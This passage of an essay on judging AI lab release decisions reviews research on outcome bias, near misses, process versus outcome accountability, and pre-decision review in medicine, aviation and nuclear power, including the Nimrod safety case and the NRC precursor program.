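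An AI lab could interpret the same incident either way. In the version of the imagined release where the criminals gave up, the lab could record that no customer suffered harm, or that only the criminals' mistake kept the hospitals open. Both statements would be true, but the second is more likely to lead staff to fix the safeguards.

### Known faults and familiar risks

Organizations can learn from near misses in the right conditions. *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, from Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business, describes a study by Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley of airline data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognized category that had caused accidents before, but they could miss the lessons of other near misses. This is discouraging for AI, because a lab releasing a new kind of model may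 face dangers that fit no recognized category and have never caused an accident.

The researchers also discuss Southwest Airlines Flight 1455, which overran a short runway in Burbank, California, in March 2000, broke through a metal fence and stopped near a gas station. The pilots had used a steep, fast approach that had worked before. The researchers call this a clear example of the normalization of deviance, in which a risky practice becomes routine because it seems to cause no harm.

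The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced that term in a study of the space shuttle Challenger. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but the shuttles returned safely. Engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed, and Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. NASA later grew used to insulating foam breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank. In 2003, foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing another seven people.

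A detailed history like Vaughan's can show how sensible people came to accept a fault over several years, which a short experiment can't do. But it isn't evidence of how often tolerating a known fault ends in disaster, because people seldom investigate programs that were lucky. Baron and Hershey make a similar point about public inquiries, which rarely examine policy decisions that turned out well. Investigators of the shuttle accidents also knew the outcome, so hindsight may have made the early warnings look clearer than they were.

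Near misses can be ambiguous even without hindsight. The airline researchers cite one month in which monitoring equipment recorded aircraft within three seconds of a possible collision on the ground 21 times at Atlanta's airport and five times at Memphis's. But Atlanta was much busier, and the rate per encounter between aircraft was almost four times as high at Memphis. The researchers also ask whether an airport with many close calls is more dangerous or just better at handling aircraft close together. The same question would apply to a lab that recorded many attacks on its models and stopped all of them.

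### Luck in sports and business

People rating imaginary decisions for a researcher may not think as hard as people with money or a reputation at stake. To study decisions with real stakes, economists look for cases in which luck decided the result. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, compared what professional basketball coaches did after narrow wins and narrow losses. A team that loses by one point has usually played about as well as one that wins by a point, so the result alone gives a coach little reason to change anything.

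*The Blame Game*, a Behavioral Scientist article about a study of more than 20,000 basketball games, reports that coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting players after a close loss than after a close win. Yet teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one point had almost identical records in the five games before and after. Coaches also reacted to their opponents' luck with free throws, which are unguarded shots that a coach can do almost nothing about. When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the chance of a new starting lineup in the next game rose by roughly half a percentage point.

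The economists' model suggested that these changes did harm. According to BYU News, overreacting led to about one extra loss per team each season. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found the same pattern in women's professional basketball, college basketball and the National Football League, although it had weakened over time. The coaches were reviewing their own decisions, so the pattern could also appear when a lab reviews its own releases. Some coaches, though, may have known that the loss was bad luck but made a change to satisfy angry fans or owners.

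In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) studied how soccer players were judged after their shots hit the goalpost. They report in The Conversation that 2,387 of these shots bounced into the goal and 10,679 bounced away. They matched shots taken from within 45 centimeters of each other and found no visible difference in how well the players had performed. But the players who scored got much higher ratings from journalists, and their coaches gave them more playing time in the next match.

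Pressure seems to make the bias worse. Jedelhauser and colleagues studied manager dismissals in the top five European soccer leagues from 2016 to 2021. They measured luck by how many important players the opposing teams were missing through injury, which a manager can't control. Clubs were more likely to fire unlucky managers, especially when the team was far below its preseason target. Good luck had much less effect.

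The researchers suggest that pressure distracts a club's board members and makes them less able to separate luck from skill. They acknowledge that some of the pressure may come from outside the board. Either way, the finding is worrying for AI. A government would probably be under far more pressure after a catastrophe than a soccer club is after a bad season, so it might judge a lab least fairly when its judgment had the greatest consequences.

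Company boards also react to luck. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (2021) describes Raphael Flepp's study of about 28,000 yearly observations of large American companies between 1993 and 2018. Boards dismissed a chief executive for poor performance in 2.9% of these observations. Flepp compared companies whose shareholders had made a tiny gain with those whose shareholders had made a tiny loss. Chief executives were 1.9 percentage points less likely to lose their jobs after a tiny gain, a reduction of about half.

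Comparisons around a dividing line, such as zero returns or a tied score, are almost as good as experiments, because luck largely decides who ends up on each side. But they provide little evidence about results far from the line. A company that loses half its value may well have a bad chief executive, and its board would be right to take the loss into account. The comparisons also can't show what a board was thinking. Directors might know that a tiny loss means nothing but fire the chief executive because shareholders expect it.

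Chief executives' pay also depends on luck, though not necessarily because anyone is biased. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, found that pay rose as much with a dollar earned through luck as with a dollar earned in general. They considered whether some chief executives had gained control over their own pay. Their finding that better governed companies paid less for luck fits that explanation. A chief executive who uses a lucky year to claim a raise may know that it was luck.

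Bertrand and Mullainathan's data are old, but the pattern has persisted. At American energy companies, a 10% rise in oil prices increased executives' pay by 2% (*As Luck Would Have It*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). Economists have disagreed about whether bad luck lowers pay as readily as good luck raises it. Daniel, Li and colleagues tried more than 200 versions of the analysis and found no difference (*Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, 2020).

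None of these studies asked anyone to judge an AI developer. They involve physicians, gamblers, coaches and executives, and the bias appears in enough settings that it probably affects judgments of AI labs too. The size of the effect is much harder to predict, because it varied a lot even within medicine and an AI catastrophe could be far worse than any outcome in the experiments.

### What reduces the bias

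Telling people about outcome bias is not enough to prevent it. Many of Baron and Hershey's participants already believed that results shouldn't count, but still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. When a decision turns out badly, Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing it from the decision-maker's point of view, using only what that person knew at the time. This is sensible advice for an inquiry, but their experiments did not test it.

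Some evidence supports a similar method. Aiyer and colleagues report that Sezer and colleagues reduced outcome bias in 2016 by drawing people's attention to the decision maker's intentions before asking for a judgment. People reviewing a lab could therefore read its reasons for a release before learning what happened next. Aiyer and colleagues don't say how large the reduction was. They also cite research suggesting that outcome bias is weaker among more senior people and stronger when people are thinking about their professional identity.

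Asking people to consider both possible results may also help. The students in the original bypass experiment read both versions, while each person in the replication read only one. The gap between judgments of successes and failures was smaller among the students, by about a third when the physician chose the operation and by about 70% when the patient did. But the studies also differed in their participants and number of cases, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from seeing both results. An inquiry could still try this with little effort by asking its members to write down what they would have thought of the same release if nothing had gone wrong.

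Wording and leadership both seem to affect whether people recognize near misses and act on them. In the experiments by Tinsley and colleagues, describing an event as a disaster that almost happened encouraged people to take precautions. Design World reports that a study of problems recorded during uncrewed NASA missions between 1989 and 2010 found that people recognized more near misses when leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they emphasized the project's importance. The study was observational, so the projects whose leaders talked more about safety may also have differed in other ways.

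The surest way to prevent outcome bias is to have people judge a decision before they know its result. This is impossible after a famous catastrophe, because every suitable reviewer will have heard the news. Reviewers who haven't heard may still guess the result if a regulator only asks for reviews of releases that went wrong. To prevent this, reviewers would need to see a mixture of releases, including many that ended safely, without being able to tell which were which.

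## Whether people decide better when they must answer for process or for results

The experiments on outcome bias concern people judging someone else's decision. But a lab's staff know that outsiders may judge them, and this expectation, which psychologists call accountability, could change what they decide. Process accountability means having to justify how you made a decision, while outcome accountability means having to answer for its results, however you made it.

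An evaluator gives almost no weight to results under pure process accountability, and almost none to methods under pure outcome accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) notes that most real organizations use a hybrid that gives some weight to both.

Experimenters create these conditions mainly through instructions. Sluga's doctoral dissertation, *Hour of Judgment*, describes the usual method. Before the task, the experimenter tells one group that it will have to explain its reasoning, in writing or in an interview. The other group is told either that it will have to justify its results or that only the results will count, sometimes with a bonus for good ones.

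Few experiments directly compare accountability for process with accountability for outcomes. Aleksovska (2019) counted 266 experiments on accountability of all kinds. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis, includes only nine experiments that make this comparison.

### Early results in favor of process

*What I do or how I do it* (2021) describes an influential early comparison from 1996, in which Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked people to select jurors for a fictional court case. People who had to justify their process used the information about the potential jurors more, which made their choices more accurate when the information was relevant. Their probability estimates were also better calibrated, meaning that the estimates more closely matched how often they turned out to be right.

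People held accountable for their process were more thorough, but they also considered irrelevant information more often. A lab's staff might similarly fill a safety argument with test results that have little bearing on the risk.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure without guidance. They also suggested that answering for results people can't control causes stress. Sluga doubts both explanations, because most experiments also gave the process group very little guidance, and the only one Sluga knows of that measured stress found similar levels in both groups.

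Some early findings may not be reliable. In 1992, Simonson and Staw reported that process accountability made people less likely to keep putting money into a failing project, while outcome accountability tended to make them more likely to do so. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues later copied the procedure as closely as they could and found no effect. They also found none in a second attempt with more people and a stronger form of accountability. Sluga observes that this field has almost no independent replications.

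Newer evidence also favors process, in a task somewhat like approving a release. *How to improve project funding decisions* (Van Rinsum, 2020) describes an eye-tracking experiment on how people chose which projects to fund. Those who had to answer for their process made better decisions and reached the best result more often than those who had to answer for outcomes.

### Simple and complex tasks

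The advantage of process accountability seems to depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people predicted a quantity from several clues. In the simpler tasks, each clue contributed separately to the answer, as in y = a + bx₁ + cx₂. In the more complex tasks, the effect of one clue depended on another, as when the formula also contains a term such as dx₁x₂. Process accountability consistently produced better judgments in the simple tasks, but this advantage did not extend to the complex ones.

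Their explanation is that people make such predictions either by working out how much each clue matters and adding up the effects, or by remembering similar cases and judging by resemblance. Having to justify the process makes people add up the clues more carefully, but it doesn't improve their memory for cases. Careful adding helps only when the outcome really is the sum of the clues' separate effects.

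Some later summaries go further than this result. For example, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock write that outcome accountability improved performance in the complex tasks. But Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) report in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* that accuracy in de Langhe's complex task was about the same under both kinds of accountability.

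Hoffmann and her colleagues tested whether having to explain a judgment pushes people to rely more on rules and less on remembered cases. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. These features interacted, so remembering similar bugs worked better than adding up features. One group also had to explain 20 of its 250 practice judgments well enough for someone else to reproduce them.

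The people who gave explanations did not switch to rules. In the final test, their average error was 6.2 on a 50-point scale, compared with 5.5 for people who gave none, and the statistical analysis favored no effect. A second experiment with 110 people used an additive task, where explanations should have helped, and found no benefit. Explaining a judgment only made people less confident in it. However, all participants earned money for accuracy, so these experiments show what happens when people must justify their process as well as get good results, not when they answer for process alone.

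*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* finds no significant overall difference between process and outcome accountability across its nine experiments, which had 1,080 participants. When the experiments are split by complexity, performance was better under process accountability in the three simple tasks, by 0.96 standard deviations, and better under outcome accountability in the six complex ones, by 0.48.

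There are reasons to doubt this division of tasks by complexity. Results within each group varied far more than chance would explain. Two doctoral candidates in nursing rated the tasks, and they gave inventing new product ideas the lowest possible complexity score. The meta-analysis also lists the same group sizes, 207 and 215, for two unrelated experiments, which is probably a copying error.

If complexity does matter, a release decision probably counts as complex. The risk depends on how a model's hacking ability, its access to the internet and the quality of its safeguards interact. For example, strong hacking ability adds much more risk when the safeguards are weak.

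### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so participants had little chance to learn. Chang and colleagues (2017) followed 1,850 people through a forecasting tournament, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, that ran from August 2014 to June 2015. Participants gave probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 1, 2015, and could revise their forecasts until each question closed.

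Everyone took a 90-minute course in good forecasting habits, such as checking how often similar events had happened. The researchers then randomly assigned people to outcome, process or hybrid accountability. About a third worked alone and the rest worked in teams.

In the outcome group, only accuracy counted. Its members received accuracy scores as their questions closed, about three times a month.

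Members of the process group received a monthly score from 0 to 100 for how they worked. Half of the score came from four habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years: updating forecasts often, linking to sources, opening relevant news stories and writing substantial comments. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated the members' written explanations without seeing the accompanying probabilities. Members still learned how each question ended, but they did not receive a detailed report on their accuracy until the tournament was over.

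The hybrid group received both scores, with equal weight.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a forecast. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast that gives probability p to the correct answer scores 2(1 − p)². Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. The table gives the score for each group's average forecast and how often the group's explanations persuaded the outside raters to change their forecasts.

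| Group | What counted | Brier score (lower is better) | Readings that led a rater to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | Accuracy and process, equally | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | Quality of the process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The process group's score was about 19% worse than the outcome group's. On yes-or-no questions, always giving the right answer a 63% probability would match the outcome group's score, and always giving it 59% would match the process group's. The difference is small by convention (Cohen's d = 0.23).

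Individual forecasters differed even less. Those in the process group were slightly less accurate than those in the outcome group by the Brier score, but not by a simpler measure of error. Individuals in the hybrid and outcome groups did not detectably differ. Process and outcome forecasters did about equally well on early questions, but outcome forecasters did better on later ones, which suggests that they were learning from results.

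A separate group of forecasters who answered to nobody did much worse, scoring 0.411 against 0.282 for a comparison group held accountable for outcomes (lower is better). But the unaccountable forecasters also had no training or feedback, and the two groups were not well matched, so accountability may explain only part of the gap.

Process accountability did help people share what they knew. Explanations by people held accountable for process persuaded more raters to update, and about 85% of updates in every condition made the rater more accurate. The average improvement per update was the same whichever group had written the explanation. But the process group also made the least accurate forecasts, so outsiders may be persuaded by the safety argument of a lab whose own forecasts are poor.

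Forecasters who said they used the course's guidelines were more accurate in all three groups, so the advice was probably sound. The process score may have been a poor way to encourage people to apply it well. Chang and colleagues tested only one version of each system and accept that more detailed feedback might have helped the process group.

### Following the rules too closely

Process accountability may encourage people to keep following a rule after it has stopped working. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) tested this by having people learn to predict job applicants' performance from imperfect clues. People stuck too closely to the rules when they were accountable for process and strayed too far from them when they were accountable for outcomes. Sluga notes that people did better under outcome accountability when the rule was wrong for the task.

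The experiment had only about 40 people in each condition, and the pattern could change with group norms. In two further studies, norms that focused people on themselves reduced the excessive conformity, and norms that focused them on others reduced the excessive deviation.

Most earlier experiments could not have revealed this problem. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock point out that experimenters usually did not tell the process group what counted as a good process. People who don't know what an evaluator wants tend to think hard and look for the most defensible approach. Real organizations often publish detailed procedures, so employees can protect themselves simply by following them.

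AI labs' safety frameworks contain such procedures. The imagined lab that ran all fifty required hacking tests with the model's internet access switched off made a conformity error. Its staff could have justified every step to someone who checked only whether they had followed the rules. Reviewers in other industries can also end up checking only for compliance.

*What I do or how I do it* offers evidence against the conformity objection. In two surveys of employees, with 361 and 438 people, and an experiment with 211, process accountability was associated with more willingness to try new approaches, and outcome accountability with less. The surveys can't establish cause, since adventurous employees may seek out jobs where they have to explain themselves, but the experiment showed the same pattern.

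These findings are consistent if the effect depends on whether a fixed procedure exists. The 2021 studies predicted that process accountability would encourage exploration because people choosing between old and new methods usually have no set procedure to cite in their defense. They acknowledge that a clear rule could lead people to follow it instead of exploring. Asking a lab why its tests were suitable for this particular model should therefore prompt more thought than asking whether it ran the required tests.

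People who must answer for results can also evade accountability. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) discuss managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and paying early for services, at a cost to the company. Intelligence analysts could similarly raise their accuracy scores by choosing easy questions or describing errors as "almost right".

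Tetlock and Mellers also think that scoring results can protect dissenters. An analyst whose superiors dismiss an unpopular forecast as poor work can use its score to prove them wrong. At a lab, an engineer who warned that the testers had missed a line of attack could benefit in the same way, if somebody recorded the warning and checked it.

### When people have to answer, and to whom

Either kind of accountability can fail if it comes at the wrong time or from the wrong audience. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said it helps when people know before deciding that they will have to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

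Sluga describes the experiments behind this advice. When people knew what their audience thought about a controversial issue, they shifted their stated positions toward it. When they didn't know, they considered the issue from more sides. In another of Tetlock's experiments, accountability kept people from giving too much weight to the first evidence they saw, but only if they knew they would be held accountable before they saw any evidence. People who learn only after making a decision that they must justify it tend to defend it.

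A release manager who answers only to a chief executive known to want an early launch is therefore in a bad position to think critically. The same is true of a manager who doesn't have to explain the decision until an inquiry after an attack. Either manager would probably think more carefully if they expected an outside reviewer with no known preference to question their reasoning before launch.

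### Which parts of a lab's work produce useful results

The tournament was a good setting for learning from results because questions closed regularly and had clear answers. Someone in the outcome group could receive about three rounds of scores a month, or around 30 in ten months. The reckless lab from the earlier example, with one release a month, would have an 82% chance of avoiding a catastrophe over the same period, so its managers would probably conclude from experience that their methods worked.

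*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability*, a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not improve judgment in tasks where chance played a large part. It sometimes made performance worse, although certain types of accountability helped in some contexts.

Process accountability is the more sensible choice when deciding whether to accept a small risk of catastrophe. The people who approve a release should have to explain what evidence they used and why the benefits justify the risk. The experiments support process accountability here only indirectly, since none of them involved decisions about rare disasters. The stronger reason for it is that useful results come too rarely for anyone to learn from them.

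Other parts of a lab's work produce results within days or weeks. Staff can predict a model's test score before they run the test, or how many attacks will get past a safeguard in its first month. The monitoring team can find out how many planted incidents it caught. For this work, a hybrid of process and outcome accountability seems best, because in the tournament it nearly matched outcome accountability on accuracy and process accountability on persuasive explanations. A lab needs both accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations, since the people who forecast a risk usually have to convince somebody else to act on it.

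Testers who look for new ways to defeat the safeguards probably need more freedom over their methods. Sluga cites experiments by Eskenazi in which process accountability made people worse at word puzzles that require sudden insight, although the comparison was with no accountability at all. A lab could judge these testers mainly by the serious flaws they find. It would have to decide beforehand what counts as serious. Otherwise, testers could improve their results by reporting many trivial flaws, much as the Heinz managers moved their shipments.

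Incident rates also arrive quickly, but as with near misses, a low count means little unless the team is good at noticing trouble.

Applying the tournament's results to labs also takes some guesswork, because its participants predicted events they could not influence, whereas a lab's staff can act on their own forecasts. Tetlock and Mellers call one version of this problem a self-negating prophecy. If a tester warns that an attack is likely and the lab strengthens its safeguards, the attack may never happen and the forecast will look wrong. Stating which safeguards a forecast assumes would reduce this problem, but nobody can observe what would have happened if the lab had not strengthened them.

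It is also uncertain whether people who become good at predicting common events will judge rare ones well. In the earlier example, the careful lab and the reckless one differ only in whether the risk is 0.1% or 2%. If no catastrophe follows a release, forecasts of 0.1% and 2% both get nearly perfect Brier scores, at 0.000002 and 0.0008.

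## Institutions that review risky decisions before harm occurs

Medicine, nuclear power and aviation, like AI labs, can't wait for disasters to show which decisions were bad. These three fields rely partly on ex ante review, in which people other than the decision-maker examine a decision before anyone knows its result. Some of these reviews have existed for decades, so researchers and accident investigators have had time to study how well they work.

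### Research ethics committees

A scientist who wants to experiment on people usually needs approval from a research ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board. An American committee has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. The members read the consent form and the protocol, which describes what will happen to participants and why. According to *Ethical issues in epidemiologic research and public health practice*, review should ensure that a study has a favorable balance of benefits and risks, selects participants fairly and obtains proper consent. The committee can approve the study, require changes or reject it.

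In practice, committees give some of these duties much more attention than others. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 committees at large American medical institutions. The committees asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. But half of the reviews included no comparison of risks and benefits, and 21% of the reviews of riskier studies did not cover ways to reduce the risk, though members may have considered these questions privately.

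Committees also disagree about the same protocol. One research team asked committees in Europe and Israel to approve a study of the genetics of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study only observed patients. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* reports that decisions differed between centers in three countries, and that one country did not let any of its citizens take part. Across all countries and institutions, the team lost a total of 74 months of recruiting time to slow approvals in the first two years. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* cites a national study that lost six to eight months to multiple reviews.

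Some disagreement is reasonable, because the ethical questions are hard and each committee is small. Checklists can make committees more consistent, and some people have suggested that committees should only check consistency with administrative codes. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* argues against this because new research keeps raising ethical problems that are harder to standardize. A reviewer of a new kind of AI model would also face problems that are hard to standardize.

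Nobody knows how much research ethics committees protect participants. Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, found 43 studies of American committees. Many examined how committees were organized, how long they took or how much they varied, but none measured whether review made participants safer. According to *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, this is hard to measure partly because researchers can't easily expose a comparison group to experiments without review, and studying one committee's decisions would miss the effect of the system as a whole. For example, scientists who expect a review may drop a dangerous idea before any committee sees it.

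### Drug approval

Drug regulators have a better record to learn from, because they make many similar decisions and can follow what happens to patients afterward. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The agency's physicians and statisticians receive results from laboratory, animal and human studies, including data on individual patients that they can analyze themselves.

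Before a large trial, a drug company writes down which outcome will count as success and how it will analyze the data, often after discussing the plan with the FDA. If the plan was to count heart attacks and the drug doesn't prevent any, the company can't easily switch to a blood test result that happened to improve. Public registration of trials also lets outsiders check for such changes.

For difficult decisions, the FDA can ask a committee of outside experts to hear the evidence in public and vote. The agency doesn't have to follow the vote. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that it departed from its committees' advice about 22% of the time between 2008 and 2015, usually by being more cautious. The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is a famous exception. In November 2020, 10 of 11 committee members voted against treating the one favorable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked,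 and the remaining member was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug in 2021 anyway, and three members resigned. Because the vote was public, outsiders could see which objection the agency had overruled. Anthropic, by contrast, has not committed to publishing the internal criticism of its risk reports.

Drugs can turn out to have serious safety problems after regulators approve them. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them (32%), the agency later issued a safety announcement or added its strongest warning, or the drug was withdrawn for safety reasons, which happened to only three. A drug's first problem typically emerged about four years after approval.

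A safety warning issued after approval is weak evidence that the FDA decided badly. By the rule of three, a trial in which none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction can't rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000, and a drug with that risk would harm about 1,000 of the first million people who took it. But Downing and colleagues also found that safety problems were more common among drugs approved close to the agency's deadline for a decision, which suggests but doesn't prove that hurrying made the reviews worse. No single drug could have revealed this pattern, and AI labs don't have the hundreds of comparable decisions that let regulators use outcomes to improve their process.

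### Safety cases and the Nimrod

Nobody can test a nuclear plant or an oil platform on thousands of volunteers, so Britain requires the operator to make a safety case, which is an argument from evidence to a claim about safety. For an aircraft, the claim might be that a fire in a particular fuel bay is very unlikely to destroy the plane. The argument could be that leaking fuel can't reach anything hot, and that a suppression system would put out a fire if it did. The evidence would be leak tests, maintenance records and trials of the suppression system. If the bay turns out to have no suppression system, the second part of the argument fails, even if the leak tests were thorough.

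In the British nuclear industry, the regulator's specialists assess the safety case and can refuse permission to operate. Britain introduced a similar requirement offshore after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Military aircraft came under a safety case rule in 2002, but the armed forces had no independent airworthiness authority to enforce it.

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The *Nimrod Review* (2009), an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the fire started when fuel touched a hot pipe, and that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

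The Nimrod had a safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work but left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately hid the scale of these gaps from its customer, the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's project team failed to read the reports carefully and later classified the fire hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off on the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

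The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years without a disaster. But there had been warnings during that time. Nimrods had leaked fuel for decades, and in 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another plane in the fleet.

Haddon-Cave (2017) says in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that few of the people who flew and repaired Nimrod aircraft knew the safety case existed, and that audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process rather than the substance. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

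Haddon-Cave knew about the explosion, so hindsight may have made the fire risk look more obvious to him than it would have looked in 2004. But an adviser who signs off on reports without reading them has failed at the job, whether or not an accident follows.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable". He recommended making them shorter, writing them in-house with the help of crews and maintenance staff, and renaming them "Risk Cases" to stop people from assuming safety from the start. His December 2009 statement reports that the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including one for an independent airworthiness authority.

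### Leveson's criticism of safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem goes beyond one bad safety case. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports her description of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. Her best-known objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a plane is safe will mostly look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's.

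According to a participant in the 2014 mailing-list discussion *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, she also claims that regulators who rely on safety cases are more likely to accept an unsafe system than regulators who check that the developer took specific precautions.

Other safety engineers accept only part of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject objections that rest on false premises, such as the idea that people write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. In another discussion that year, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who assess civil aircraft don't suffer badly from the same bias. A participant in the first discussion added that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regulation.

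Settling the dispute would require comparing accident rates under the two systems in otherwise similar industries, and neither side has that evidence. The Nimrod accident shows that a safety case can be worthless, but it doesn't show that a checklist would have found the fire hazard. Habli and colleagues point out that one could ask whether any safety activity works and is worth the cost, and that nobody has answered this for most of them.

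Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that removing confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Putting a number on one's confidence in the argument is no easy solution either, because *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any such method would give trustworthy results in practice.

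A more promising remedy is to have someone else challenge the argument. Haddon-Cave cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly, who warned that organizations often have people who can write a safety case but not people who can challenge one. A good regulator can do this, but the method then depends on the regulator. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists that dependence among the standing criticisms of safety cases.

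### Measuring how close a nuclear plant came to disaster

American nuclear plants must report certain failures and shutdowns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor program to work out how close such events came to damaging a reactor's core. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a second analyst and a manager check each evaluation of a potential precursor. If an event is risky enough to count as a precursor, the plant's operator gets 30 days to comment. The NRC keeps the program independent of the staff who license plants, and it publishes the detailed analyses.

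The analysts calculate the conditional probability of core damage given what had already gone wrong. They mark the failed equipment as failed in a computer model of the plant, then add up the probabilities of all the remaining ways the core could be damaged.

In a simplified example, a nuclear plant loses its outside power. The core will be damaged only if a backup generator fails, with a probability of 1 in 50, and a separate emergency pump also fails, with a probability of 1 in 100. If the two failures are independent, the probability of core damage after the power loss is 1/50 × 1/100, or 1 in 5,000. If the generator was already broken when the power went out, the probability is 1 in 100. The reactor could escape damage in both cases, but core damage was 50 times as likely in the second.

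Real events can look more frightening than they are. In March 2024, a transformer failed at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, causing an automatic shutdown and a fire that burned for 41 minutes. Part of the safety equipment lost outside power, and a diesel generator took over. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) puts the probability of core damage, given this event, at 6 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 in 170,000. That was below the threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ for that kind of event at Waterford, so the analysts did not class it as a precursor. By contrast, when the Catawba 2 reactor lost outside power during a storm in 1996, one of its backup generators was unavailable, and the analysts put the chance of core damage at 1 in 500.

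The NRC identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A simple count of near misses, like the one in the earlier example of two labs, would have given those two events the same weight as each of the other 72.

The program cannot close a plant. It sends its analyses to operators, and the NRC reports the most serious events to Congress. The NRC interprets the lack of a significant increase in precursors as a sign that its oversight remains effective. That reading is generous because 74 events are too few to reveal a modest change, and failures of backup generators have recently matched their highest three-year total. The calculations also depend on the plant models, most of which leave out internal fires, internal floods or both, so analysts must assess those dangers separately.

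### Confidential reports and the Washington collision

Most aviation near misses come to light only if somebody reports them. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

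The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA, which punishes violations, promises not to seek the reports or use them for enforcement, except when they concern crimes or accidents.

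Filing a report also brings limited immunity. The FAA may still find that someone broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's certificate if four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must have had no violation in the previous five years and must have filed the report within ten days.

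NASA's reporting system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, but NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". The volume of reports shows that people trust the system enough to use it, but not whether anyone acts on what they report.

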